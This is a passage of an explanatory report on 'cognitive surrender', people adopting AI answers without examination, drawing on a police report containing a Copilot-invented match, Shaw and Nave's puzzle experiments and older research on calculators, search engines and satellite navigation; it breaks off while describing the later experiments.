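# Cognitive surrender: whether people are handing their thinking over to AI, and how anyone could tell

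## What the claim says and where the term came from

Cognitive surrender means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no examination, instead of forming a judgement. An October 2025 report by West Midlands Police, a British force, contains a plain example. The report set out the intelligence behind the force's advice that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match in Birmingham. It stated that Maccabi had last played in the United Kingdom on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United, but no such match took place. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary, reports that one interviewee from the force traced the statement to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI tool, and called it "an AI hallucination". The chief constable had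 told the inspectors and Parliament that the force used no AI for the report, but he later acknowledged in a letter to MPs that it had, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee, quoted in the British Jewish newspaper The JC, concluded that the force "failed to do even basic due diligence" on its information, including the part that AI had made up.

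The local safety advisory group settled on excluding the fans on 16 October, after a police briefing that did not include the invented match. The written report that did include it came eight days later, so Computing's headline, which puts the error "behind" the ban, is too strong. But the group's chair had said the group would treat the report as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", so people were about to rely on the false information.

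Even in this case the surrender is an inference, drawn from a wrong answer and no sign that anyone checked it. Nobody recorded what the officer thought when Copilot returned its answer. The officer may have read it, found it plausible and moved on, or may have meant to check it and run out of time. Cooke also concluded that confirmation bias (the readiness to accept whatever fits an existing view) had affected the force's whole assessment of the Maccabi fans. That bias could let through a false statement from any source, human or machine.

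### Three claims under one name

People who warn about cognitive surrender usually make more than one claim, often within a sentence or two of each other:

- **The existence claim:** people sometimes accept AI answers unexamined.
- **The prevalence claim:** this is common, and growing.
- **The erosion claim:** it weakens what people can do on their own.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?* includes three claims about cognitive surrender: that it exists, that it is rising, and that it could cause people to lose the capacity to think. The piece is an interview with Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, the two researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School who applied the term to AI. Shaw pointed to the phrase "The Rise of Cognitive Surrender" in the title of their paper and said "we now know that this phenomenon exists". Nave feared that humans might lose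 "our capacity to think". Showing that the phenomenon exists doesn't establish that it is rising, or that a rise would cause anyone to lose that capacity.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) directly addresses only whether cognitive surrender happens. Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot set up to give some wrong answers, and recorded whether people took its answers. They describe the result as a snapshot of decisions under a single set of exposures. This can't show a trend, so the "rise" in the paper's full title is a prediction or an impression. They also didn't test whether months of such use make people worse at reasoning, and they list that kind of long-run study as future work.

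A well-designed experiment is enough to test the existence claim. The experimenter has the AI give answers known to be wrong, sees who adopts them, and compares those people with others who had no AI, since some would have made the same mistake unaided. Testing the prevalence claim requires studying ordinary users outside the laboratory as they do their ordinary tasks, counting both the times they could have surrendered and the times they did, and taking measurements on at least two dates.

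Testing the erosion claim requires measuring how people perform without AI. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on generative AI and human capability, distinguishes assisted performance from retained competence. The work a person does with a chatbot can keep improving while the person's own abilities shrink, and the decline can't be detected from the quality of that work. The review therefore calls for evidence of retention (whether people can still do the task later) and transfer (whether they can handle a new problem of the same kind).

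The erosion claim doesn't follow from the other two, because surrender and erosion can each happen without the other. A tourist who lets a chatbot translate a menu, in a language she doesn't know and never meant to learn, surrenders completely but has no skill to lose. A driver who uses satellite navigation with good judgement, ignoring it when it suggests a flooded road, may still forget the way across town.

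Headline writers have not distinguished between the claims. Gizmodo's *'Cognitive Surrender' Is a New and Useful Term for How AI Melts Brains* is about people accepting a chatbot's answers in one sitting. An Agence France-Presse report in the South China Morning Post, *Is artificial intelligence causing a rise in natural human stupidity?* (2026), has an equally lurid headline, but its evidence fits the headline better. It cites a study of 1,222 people who did worse once the AI tools were unavailable.

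### The older psychology

Shaw and Nave built their idea on dual-process theory, a family of psychological accounts that divide thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast, intuitive and nearly effortless, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and tiring. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized these labels in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

A stock puzzle, which Gizmodo repeats, illustrates the difference. If five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100? Most people think of "100 minutes" before they have worked anything out. The right answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in five minutes and all 100 work at the same time. On the usual account, people give the intuitive answer unless they notice some conflict or uncertainty, and only then begin to deliberate. Not all psychologists accept that there are two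 separate systems, and Shaw and Nave themselves call the scheme "simplistic". For this report, it is enough that people can answer with or without checking, and that checking takes effort.

People tend to save that effort, and psychologists call them "cognitive misers". The habit is mostly sensible, since nobody could deliberate over every choice in a day. It also varies from person to person, and researchers measure a trait called need for cognition, the degree to which someone seeks out and enjoys hard thinking. A chatbot makes a finished answer easier to get. Suppose that someone half-reads the widget puzzle, asks a chatbot, and gets back "100 minutes" with a tidy two-line explanation. The reply matches their gut feeling and reads well, so they never feel the doubt that would normally make them deliberate. Shaw and Nave argue that fluent, confident output makes people less likely to scrutinize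 it in this way. They add the AI to the theory as a "System 3", a source of reasoning outside the brain.

People deferred to machines long before chatbots, and psychologists have studied the habit as automation bias since at least the 1990s; Shaw and Nave cite a 1996 paper by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong recommendation, like a pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because a warning light came on. The police report looks like this kind of error. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system gave no warning, despite other clear signs of trouble.

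Shaw and Nave justify a separate term by arguing that automation bias concerns specific errors, whereas cognitive surrender is a broader disposition to depend on the machine. Under this definition, surrender includes accepting answers that are right. If Copilot had returned a real fixture and the officer had copied it just as carelessly, the surrender would have been equally complete, but there would have been no error to find. Surrender is therefore easiest to detect when the answer is wrong, though such cases are probably a small share of the total.

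How far people defer to a machine seems to depend on the task and on what they have seen the machine do. Shaw and Nave cite experiments from 2015 in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and others from 2019 in which people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a human's. Another view is that cognitive surrender is not new, because people have always borrowed conclusions they did not understand. Gizmodo illustrates this with an old television sitcom whose hero takes every problem to his wise neighbour, accepts all of the advice and then garbles it. If AI has added anything, it may be that people can now borrow conclusions more easily and on more subjects.

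### From theology to software

The phrase "cognitive surrender" is about half a century old. In 1977 the sociologist Peter Berger, writing in the journal *Theological Studies*, accused three American theologians of "cognitive surrender" to the secular world, meaning that they let secular thought decide what religious language could mean. (Gizmodo dates his use of the phrase to the 1990s, which is too late.) The three replied the following year in *Responses to Peter Berger* (Gilkey, Ogden and Tracy, 1978), where Langdon Gilkey complained that such phrases were "more emotive and polemical than precise". He argued that if the accusation meant anything, it meant that a theology rested solely on secular modes of inquiry and accepted them as the only standard for judging it. The AI sense is similar in that someone lets an outside authority set the standard of judgement, and it is open to the same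 complaint of imprecision until somebody says how to measure it.

Shaw and Nave's preprint is dated 11 January 2026. Software researchers picked up the term before most of the press. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), which appeared in March, uses it to explain how programming teams stop understanding their own systems. Programmers have long used "technical debt" for the future cost of quick fixes in code. "Cognitive debt" is the corresponding loss of understanding, where the software runs but nobody on the team can say why it works. According to the paper, teams build up this debt through cognitive surrender, and they don't see it growing even when they have knowingly chosen speed over understanding.

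The term got wider attention in April. Kyle Orland wrote about it for the technology site Ars Technica on 3 April, and Gizmodo followed. The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026) records a call on 7 April in which Nave and Shaw took questions. Within a week they were also guests on a psychology podcast, in the You Are Not So Smart episode *How to preserve your critical thinking and avoid cognitive surrender* (2026). By June, Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender' to describe what happens*, had summed up the paper as people accepting wrong AI answers 80 percent of the time. That figure comes from the first experiment and counts only the occasions when participants chose to consult the chatbot, which they did roughly half the time they could. Without that condition, the figure seems to apply to everyone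 who has access to an AI.

In *Cognitive Surrender*, a blog post of 5 May 2026, the software engineer Addy Osmani applied the term to developers who accept code from an AI agent without first forming a view of what the code should do. He argued that they have nothing to override because they have nothing to compare the output with. He also wrote that most engineers were doing this without noticing, a claim that rests on his experience of the trade.

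By November Osmani was working on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and had refined the idea in a long post. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic工程师警告：AI智能体越强，人类越易陷入“认知投降”* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, he now distinguished three conditions. In offloading, people hand over the task but still answer for the result. In deferral, they stop treating the output as a hypothesis to verify and build the next step on it. In surrender, they adopt the output as their own judgement and no longer see a need to check it. He described a gradual slide in which a user reads the agent's first report closely, skims the second, and looks only at the outline of the third. In his view, better models make this worse because obvious mistakes become rare and vigilance is seldom rewarded. This mechanism is plausible, but experiments lasting a single session could hardly detect it.

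*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, an October 2026 study of software practitioners' accounts, treats surrender as both a cause and a result of lost understanding. Developers who accept code without examining it come to understand their system less, which leaves them less able to check the next piece of code, so they accept that too. Such accounts can suggest how this process works, but they can't establish how often it happens. The loss is also narrow, since a programmer can lose track of one codebase and remain a good programmer. The broader fear is of losing the skills themselves, as in the headline of TechRadar's *'Skills you stop exercising are going to go away'*, which quotes an Anthropic engineer.

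Education researchers made the boldest use of the term. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a May 2026 study of student mathematics logs, interprets its findings as a sign of surrender "operating at population scale". Researchers had extended the concept from a laboratory puzzle task to whole cohorts of students in about four months.

### How many people use AI

The claim about the population matters because so many people use AI. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in "DevDay 2026 Recap" (September 2026). ChatGPT had a little over 800 million a year earlier, according to "ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman" (Tech.eu, October 2025). Alphabet announced in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before ("Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says", PPC Land, October 2026).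 The two companies' figures can't be added to get a total number of users, because many people use both products and one company counts by the week and the other by the month.

At this scale, even rare behaviour involves many people. If one in a hundred of OpenAI's weekly users accepted one answer without examining it in a week, that would be 12 million unexamined answers.

But usage figures don't measure surrender. A weekly user may have asked for a limerick, argued with the chatbot for an hour, or checked every line it wrote, and all of these people count the same. Growth in use doesn't show that surrender is growing either. As a hypothetical example, if 3 percent of 800 million users surrendered in a given week of 2025, and 2 percent of 1.2 billion did in a week of 2026, the number surrendering would be 24 million both times, even though the number of users had grown by half and the average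 user had become more careful.

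## How surrender differs from using a tool

Two people can ask a chatbot the same question, get the same reply and act on it in the same way, yet only one of them may have surrendered. That depends on what each person did with the question before the reply came and with the reply afterwards. Attempts to define the difference start from cognitive offloading, an older idea in psychology.

### Offloading and the extended mind

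The psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert gave offloading its usual definition in a 2016 review article, *Cognitive Offloading*. It means using a physical action to change what the mind has to process in a task, so as to make the task less demanding. People offload when they tilt their heads to read a crooked sign, count on their fingers, or set an alarm instead of trying to remember an appointment. Risko and Gilbert also stressed that people decide whether to offload partly by guessing how well they would manage unaided, and that the guess can be wrong. Someone who underrates her memory will write down things she would have remembered.

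This definition doesn't require the person to stay in charge. A student who types a maths problem into a chatbot and copies out the answer is offloading by the 2016 definition, because he has used a physical action to make the task less demanding. Shaw and Nave use the word more narrowly, to mean the strategic delegation of a discrete task, such as a sum on a calculator, by someone who goes on reasoning. They call it surrender when the person stops reasoning. Osmani makes much the same distinction, and *Faster Completion, Less Learning* even credits the narrow sense to Risko and Gilbert. Older research on "offloading" in the broad sense may include behaviour that Shaw and Nave would call surrender.

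In their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that an external object can be part of a person's mind. In their view, a process that would count as thinking if it happened inside the head also counts when it happens outside. They gave the example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address. Inga, whose memory works normally, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers held that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook.

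They didn't extend this to every tool. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can easily consult it, and automatically accepts what he finds in it. They were less sure about a fourth condition, that the information is in the notebook because Otto had once consciously endorsed it.

One of these conditions, automatic acceptance, helps to make the notebook part of Otto's mind, but critics worried about surrender object to people accepting a chatbot's answer in the same way. The last, tentative condition separates the two cases, because Otto is reading a judgement he once made himself, but the chatbot's user never made the one she is reading. Osmani cites comments in *Time* magazine in which Clark contrasted delegating to an AI system with cooperating with it. In cooperation, a person's questions improve the system's output and the output improves the next questions.

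### The routes in Tri-System Theory

Shaw and Nave add System 3 to the two older systems and call the result Tri-System Theory. They define System 3 as outside the brain, automatic, dependent on data, and responsive to input from people and the environment. They then describe several routes from a question to an answer. The widget puzzle from earlier, where the tempting answer is 100 minutes and the right one is five, can illustrate each route.

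| Route | What the person does first | What the person does with an AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | Thinks "100 minutes" and feels no doubt | Never asks for one; writes down 100 |
| Deliberation | Thinks "100 minutes", senses that something is off and works out how fast one machine goes | Never asks for one; writes down 5 |
| Offloading | Starts on the puzzle, then asks the AI for help with it | Fits the reply into their own reasoning, then decides |
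| Surrender | Glances at the puzzle, perhaps has a hunch, and asks the AI | Adopts the reply without checking it, at most feeling that it looks right |
| Autopilot | Passes the puzzle to the AI without taking it in | Submits the reply |

Shaw and Nave also allow for mixed routes. Someone may ask the AI first and check its answer before adopting it, or may adopt the answer and only afterwards think up reasons why it is right. Over time, repeated exposure to AI answers may change people's hunches, so that a person who once thought "100 minutes" comes to think "five" straight away.

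An AI can prompt deliberation as well as replace it. If a user expects the answer to a puzzle to be 100 and the chatbot gives five, the surprise may make her work it out.

The paper isn't always consistent in how it separates surrender from offloading. Early on, Shaw and Nave list following Google Maps through unfamiliar streets among the ways people hand over reasoning, and they say such behaviour reflects cognitive surrender. Later they give satellite navigation as their example of offloading. Both descriptions can be true, depending on the driver and the day. But then knowing that someone used satellite navigation and followed its directions isn't enough to tell whether they were surrendering or offloading.

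The same difficulty affects how they classify behaviour in their experiments. When a participant consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they counted following it as surrender and rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading. But a participant who followed it may have worked through the explanation with some care and been persuaded by a bad argument, and the surrender route rules out such deliberation. Another may have solved the puzzle alone, opened the chat out of curiosity and ignored the reply, and so offloaded nothing in either sense of the word. Surrender and autopilot also look alike in the data, since they differ only in whether the person took the puzzle in at all.

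### Deferral

Shaw and Nave's routes all end in a response, which suits a puzzle but not a long piece of work. Osmani's middle stage, deferral, covers what happens during the work, when people build on output they haven't checked. In English, "deferral" can mean either yielding to someone else's view or putting something off, and 凤凰网 translates it as postponing judgement.

Postponing judgement on an answer is different from adopting it as one's own. If the officer who found the invented football match meant to check it later, that was deferral, and the officer might have said so if a colleague had asked. But once an unchecked statement is in a report, readers can't tell whether its author still had doubts or had surrendered.

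Deferral is especially likely with AI agents, which carry out many steps and can run several jobs at once. Osmani uses "orchestration tax" for the gap between how fast agents produce work and how fast a person can review it carefully and be willing to answer for it. Someone with six finished jobs waiting may intend to review them all, but if six more arrive before she is done, her intention makes little difference to whether she does.

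### Pritchard on who keeps charge

For the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, the difference between using a tool and surrendering to it depends on the kind of technology. His 2026 article in the *International Journal of Human–Computer Interaction* is titled *Why Technology Doesn't Normally Make You Dumber, but Agentic AI Will*. Agentic AI is software that pursues a goal through a series of steps, many of which it chooses itself.

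*Faster Completion, Less Learning* draws on Pritchard for the idea that an ordinary tool takes over a narrow task while the user retains "the executive cognitive process". That process includes deciding what the problem is, which method to try and whether the result is good enough. The implied argument is roughly that people keep an ability by using it. A calculator does the multiplication but leaves the executive work to its user, who may do more of it with the time saved. An agent that plans the job, carries it out and reports that it has finished leaves the user little executive work. On this argument, relying on such agents will weaken people's executive ability, even though decades of calculators and spreadsheets did it no harm.

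In an earlier paper, *Extended Virtue Epistemology*, Pritchard argued that a process partly outside the head can give someone knowledge, but that there are limits to how far intellectual virtues (good traits of mind, such as carefulness) can be extended in the same way. For example, a cook who reads an accurate thermometer knows the oven's temperature, but owning the thermometer doesn't make her a careful cook.

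The weak point is the word "will", because delegating a job can move executive work up a level without removing it. An editor who stops writing articles still decides what the newspaper should cover and which drafts are good enough to print. Some users of agents may keep doing this higher-level work while others stop, and Peine and Abhari (2026), in *Agentic AI and Delegation Paradox*, argue that both happen. They say delegation lets people handle more but weakens the self-control that keeps their reasoning disciplined, so similar systems can have opposite effects on different users. This is also a theory, and it predicts less than Pritchard's, but it doesn't require everyone to use an agent in the same way.

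Pritchard's reassurance about ordinary technology is also open to challenge. Turner (2022) argued in *Neuromedia, Cognitive Offloading, and Intellectual Perseverance* that a future device linking the brain directly to online information could weaken perseverance, the disposition to keep going at a hard intellectual task. If that is right, offloading could harm people even when they remain fully in charge of what they offload.

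### One problem, three ways

A shop blends coffee costing £8 a kilo with coffee costing £14 a kilo to make 30 kilos of a blend costing £10 a kilo. How many kilos of each does it need?

The first student uses a calculator. She calls the amount of cheaper coffee *x*, so the amount of more expensive coffee is 30 − *x*, and she writes 8*x* + 14(30 − *x*) = 10 × 30. The calculator gives her 420 for 14 × 30. She rearranges the equation to 6*x* = 120 and gets 20 kilos of the cheaper coffee and 10 of the more expensive one. If she had mistyped 14 × 30 as 14 × 3, she would have got minus 43 kilos of the cheaper coffee and known that something had gone wrong.

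The second student asks a chatbot, but first she notices that £10 is closer to £8 than to £14, so the blend must contain more of the cheaper coffee. The chatbot gives several lines of neat working but gets the amounts the wrong way round, with 10 kilos of the cheaper coffee and 20 of the more expensive one. She expected the opposite, so she checks the cost. It comes to £80 plus £280, or £360, which is £12 a kilo rather than £10. She goes back through the chatbot's working and finds the line where it swapped the two amounts. The chatbot did all of the algebra, far more than the calculator did, but she still decided whether to accept the answer.

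The third student pastes the problem into the same chatbot and copies the same wrong answer, 10, onto his worksheet. If the next question asks for the total cost of the cheaper coffee, he may correctly multiply 10 by £8 himself but get £80 instead of £160. He was deferring to the chatbot if he meant to check the 10 later, and surrendering if it never occurred to him to check it.

One test that separates these students is whether they formed an independent view. Osmani recommends writing down an expectation, even three lines of it, before reading an agent's output. The second student expected only that there would be more cheap coffee than expensive coffee, and that was enough to catch the error. But an independent view isn't strictly necessary, because a fourth student with no expectation could paste in the problem, check the two amounts that came back by multiplying them out, and catch the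 error just as surely.

So it also matters whether and how the person checked the output. Reading it and finding it plausible is a weak check, since the chatbot's wrong working looked as neat as correct working would have. Asking the same source for a second opinion may not be much better. According to 凤凰网, Osmani points out that an agent can write both a program and its tests, so the same mistake can appear in both and the tests will pass. Multiplying out the coffee prices is a better check because it depends only on the problem.

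The most informative test is whether the person would have noticed an error, because it covers everything the other two are meant to check. The question is hypothetical, so researchers have to plant errors to answer it. The result also depends on which errors they plant. A programmer may spot a function that doesn't exist but miss a subtle change in the order of two operations.

The last test, who answers for the result, is weak because people remain responsible whether or not they have done anything to deserve it. All three students answer for their worksheets, including the third, who will lose the marks, and the West Midlands force had to answer for its report. It is more useful to ask whether people can explain the answer. The first two students could say why there must be more of the cheaper coffee, while the third could only say where he got his numbers. Osmani suggests much the same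 test for engineers: someone who defends a design choice in a meeting but can't reconstruct the reason for it probably got their confidence from the model.

### Relying on experts

Few people would say that a patient who takes the tablets her doctor prescribes has stopped thinking, but she would fail nearly all of these tests. She has no independent view of the right dose, doesn't examine the prescription and wouldn't notice if it were slightly wrong.

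The philosopher John Hardwig defended this kind of reliance in his 1985 paper *Epistemic Dependence*. He argued that a layperson who has good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim also has good reason to believe the claim, even without knowing or understanding the expert's reasons. Experts rely on one another in the same way. Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the experiment alone because it took too many kinds of skill and too many years of work. He concluded that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself.

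If Hardwig is right, it can be enough to check the source instead of the answer. The patient has some evidence about her doctor: a licence, years of practice, colleagues and pharmacists who might catch a mistake, and a regulator to complain to. Someone who has compared a chatbot's past answers with the truth has evidence about the chatbot. The third student may have such evidence if the chatbot has solved his last fifty problems correctly. Not checking the next one is then easier to defend as a way of getting right answers, though not as a way of learning algebra.

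Shaw and Nave accept much of this. They write that surrender "is not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be the best choice. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw still gives reasons for treating AI differently from human experts. An expert knows one field and isn't always available, whereas a chatbot will answer on any subject at any time. Experts also hesitate, qualify their advice and admit ignorance, which prompts listeners to weigh what they say. Shaw finds that AI rarely does any of this. These are good reasons to expect people to defer to AI more, and to do so more often when they shouldn't. But they don't show that deferring to AI is a different mental act, because a confident doctor who was always available would have a similar effect.

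In the same article, Nave suggests a sharper difference, describing surrender as the moment when AI makes the decision and the person adopts it "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". Hardwig's layperson, by contrast, knows that she depends on someone else. If surrender means losing track of whose judgement it was, it is distinct from ordinary trust and more worrying, because people who don't know that they have deferred won't think to check.

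But requiring that people take the chatbot's reasoning for their own would exclude much of what researchers count as surrender. A student who pastes a word problem into a chatbot, for example, knows that he didn't solve it. Shaw and Nave say only that users "may not know when or why they have deferred", and their main measures were accuracy, use of the chatbot, whether participants followed it, and confidence. None of these shows whether participants took the chatbot's reasoning for their own. Without this condition, surrender means adopting an answer with little or no examination, which includes a good deal of sensible trust.

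### Whether a third system explains anything more

A simpler explanation of the behaviour does not require System 3. People dislike mental effort, and a chatbot offers an easy answer from a source that many of them trust. Shaw and Nave reject this as incomplete. They describe surrender as a shift in who controls the reasoning "rather than mere effort saving", with the AI's answer becoming the default.

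Their own results fit the simpler account quite well. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who enjoy hard thinking were less likely to. Access to the chatbot raised people's confidence even though about half its answers were wrong, as you would expect if they trusted it and didn't know how often it made mistakes.

Shaw and Nave designed one experiment partly to separate these explanations. They paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. They reasoned that if people deferred because they thought the AI was accurate, learning of its mistakes should make them defer less. These participants rejected wrong answers about twice as often as the others, but many still followed them. Shaw and Nave treat this remaining deference as surrender. It could equally be trust that hadn't fully adjusted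 after seven puzzles. Some participants may also have been unable to solve a puzzle such as the widget one themselves, which would make a wrong answer difficult to reject.

Researchers could test whether people defer more to a chatbot than to other sources by giving them the same right and wrong answers from a chatbot, a classmate and a printed answer sheet. If people accepted the chatbot's errors more often, even when they thought all three sources equally reliable, trust alone couldn't explain the difference. Shaw and Nave compared people who had a chatbot with people who had no help, so their experiments didn't test this.

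The name "System 3" is also a little misleading, because Systems 1 and 2 are ways a person thinks, while System 3 is something a person consults. A source outside the mind doesn't become part of it by being well informed and always available. The diagram of routes is still useful for tracking when people ask for an answer and what they do with it. At present, though, effort and trust explain most of what the diagram describes, and "surrender" is best understood as a name for a behaviour that these two factors help to produce.

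### What earlier tools did to thinking

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* relies on a contrast between generative AI and older tools. It states that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines made work much more efficient without the loss of retained knowledge that it reports for generative AI, because those tools left the reasoning to the student. It cites no evidence for this claim, but research on older tools partly supports it.

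Calculators have the best record. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart's 1986 analysis of 79 studies of school mathematics found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills, except in the fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained use seemed to hold back average pupils. Aimee Ellington's 2003 analysis of 54 studies found gains when pupils could also use calculators in the test. When they couldn't, the results were mixed, but she found no sign that calculators had held back their skills. In these studies, calculators were part of lessons, and a teacher could decide when pupils used them and what they had to learn first. A student using a chatbot alone at home has no teacher to make those decisions.

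Using a calculator doesn't guarantee that a person keeps reasoning, either. In their 2019 study *When Calculators Lie*, Mark LaCour and colleagues gave college students an on-screen calculator that displayed wrong results for some problems. The students didn't suspect many of the wrong results, and those who were less comfortable with numbers were less suspicious. The study was a planted-error test of a tool that writers on AI regularly use as their example of safe offloading.

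The best-known evidence on search engines is *Google Effects on Memory*, a 2011 paper by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner. In one experiment, people typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would save the statements recalled fewer of them afterwards than those who believed it would erase them. In another, people who had just faced hard trivia questions were slower to name the colour of words such as "Google", which suggested they were already thinking of looking the answers up.

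Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. A large replication project led by Colin Camerer repeated the colour-naming experiment in 2018 and didn't find the effect. Julia Schooler and Benjamin Storm returned to the saving experiment in 2021 and found that people did remember saved information less well, but only when they had reason to think the saving was reliable. People plausibly remember less of what they expect to find again, but that is little evidence about how they reason. A 2015 study by Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil is more relevant. After searching the internet for explanations, people rated themselves better able to explain quite different topics, as if having access to knowledge had made them feel knowledgeable. This may be a precedent for the inflated confidence that Shaw and Nave found among chatbot users.

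Satellite navigation is the clearest exception to the reassuring story. In 2008, Toru Ishikawa and colleagues had people walk through unfamiliar streets, some with a navigation device and others after someone had shown them the way. Those who used the device later drew less accurate maps of the routes. For a 2020 paper, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers and found that those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. When 13 of the drivers were retested three years later, the heavier users had declined more steeply. That follow-up was very small, and the drivers weren't randomly assigned to use GPS or do without it. Still, both studies point the same way, which makes sense because people learn less about a route when they don't have to pay attention to it.

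Drivers have surrendered to navigation devices as well. Allen Lin and colleagues collected 158 news reports of serious incidents involving such devices for their 2017 paper *Understanding "Death by GPS"*. But careful drivers who ignore bad instructions may also lose spatial knowledge, so evidence of a lost ability isn't by itself evidence of surrender.

*What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2026) sorts technology by its effect on human mental work instead of by the user's state of mind. The effect can be harmful displacement, beneficial enhancement or neutral replacement. One example compares the abacus with mental arithmetic. This approach avoids having to guess whether a person examined an answer, but it requires a way to measure harm. For a maths student, that means finding out what he can do without the tool.

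Past experience with offloading can't settle the question about AI. Lenz (2026), in *Cognitive offloading*, accepts that offloading is much older than AI and that even reading can be a form of it. But he doubts that humanity's apparent success with it so far is enough to dismiss worries about lost skills, as people often argue. One reason for doubt is that AI can take over more kinds of thinking than earlier tools could. Pillay (2026) observes in *Time* that notebooks took over memory, calculators computation and maps navigation, while AI can also summarize, analyse, come up with ideas and make decisions. A driver who lost her feel for the city still had to work out her own budget and write her own letters, but now she can ask one chatbot to do both.

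## The experiments that named the behaviour

Shaw and Nave tested their idea with puzzles that tempt people towards a particular wrong answer. The puzzles come from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which the economist Shane Frederick published in 2005. The widget question is also from this test. In its best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The ball costs five cents and the bat $1.05, but most people think of ten cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

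Such puzzles suit an experiment on surrender because checking an answer takes very little arithmetic. A person who gets "ten cents" from a chatbot can check it herself and reject it. But the puzzles are famous, and many people who take online surveys have seen them before. Shaw and Nave therefore used seven items adapted from a set that Nave and a colleague had reworded in 2022. Participants typed their answers instead of picking them from a list.

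Next to each puzzle, Shaw and Nave placed a chat window running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, each with a short explanation. On any other subject it behaved normally. Participants could consult it as often as they liked or ignore it, and they always chose the final answer themselves. Shaw and Nave ran three experiments and registered their predictions in advance. In total, 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at a puzzle, or "trials".

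### The first experiment

Shaw and Nave ran the first experiment with 359 people in a university laboratory. They gave 238 of them the assistant, and the other 121 worked alone. Those who worked alone got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. Those with the assistant got 71.0 percent right on trials where it would give the correct answer, and 31.5 percent on trials where it would give a wrong one. Both figures include trials where the participant didn't open the chat.

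Because the wrong answers were assigned to trials at random, the gap between 71.0 and 31.5 percent must come from the advice. But only part of that gap is a sign of surrender. Nave said on the Capitol Forum call that you would expect good advice to raise accuracy "no matter what people do". He found it more telling that people whose assistant was wrong did worse than people with no assistant.

Reports of the study tend to leave out that people with the assistant did a little better overall than those who worked alone. The assistant was right in about half the trials, and people who had it got roughly 51 percent of answers right. If they had kept using it in the same way, it would have needed to be right only about 36 percent of the time for them to match the people working alone. The assistant's wrong answer was the one most people were already inclined to give, so bad advice often led to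 a mistake they would have made anyway, while good advice often prevented one.

The assistant raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. At the end of the session, people who had worked alone rated their confidence in their answers at 65.3 out of 100 on average, while those with the assistant rated theirs at 77.0. Both groups were more confident than their scores justified. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not reliably less confident than those who got less. But each person gave only one rating for the whole session, so the ratings don't measure confidence in any particular wrong answer.

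### What "four in five" counts

The widely reported 80 percent figure covers only the trials on which participants opened the chat, as Shaw pointed out in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. On those trials in the first experiment, participants followed the chat's wrong answers 79.8 percent of the time and its right answers 92.7 percent of the time.

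When the assistant was wrong, participants opened the chat on 52.8 percent of trials and followed its advice on 79.8 percent of those. They therefore followed wrong advice from the chat on about 42 percent of all trials where it was available.

Even 42 percent is too high an estimate of how much the assistant changed. Someone might read the bat-and-ball puzzle, think "ten cents", open the chat to check and see "ten cents" there too. Shaw and Nave would count this as following wrong advice, even though the person would have given the same answer without it. The group that worked alone got 54.2 percent of the puzzles wrong, which gives an idea of how common this was. On trials with a wrong assistant, people got 68.5 percent wrong, so the wrong assistant added about 14 wrong answers per 100 trials.

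All three numbers are correct. Once people had asked for advice, they followed it 80 percent of the time when it was wrong. They both asked for wrong advice and followed it 42 percent of the time, and their results fell by 14 points. None of these figures is a share of people, because the same participant could follow one wrong answer and reject the next, and both choices were counted.

The 14-point drop is an average over all trials, including those where people never opened the chat. If the assistant made no difference on those trials, the drop was about 27 points on the trials where people did open it. That is a large effect for a puzzle anyone can check with a pencil. The 27-point figure is an estimate, because people chose when to ask and may have asked mostly about the puzzles they found hardest.

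### A time limit, then pay and feedback

Shaw and Nave expected a time limit to make people rely on the assistant more. In their second experiment, 485 people had access to it, and 228 of them had 30 seconds for each puzzle. Everyone also got one puzzle without the assistant, at a random point, as a comparison. The third experiment had 450 participants, 238 of whom got feedback and earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer.

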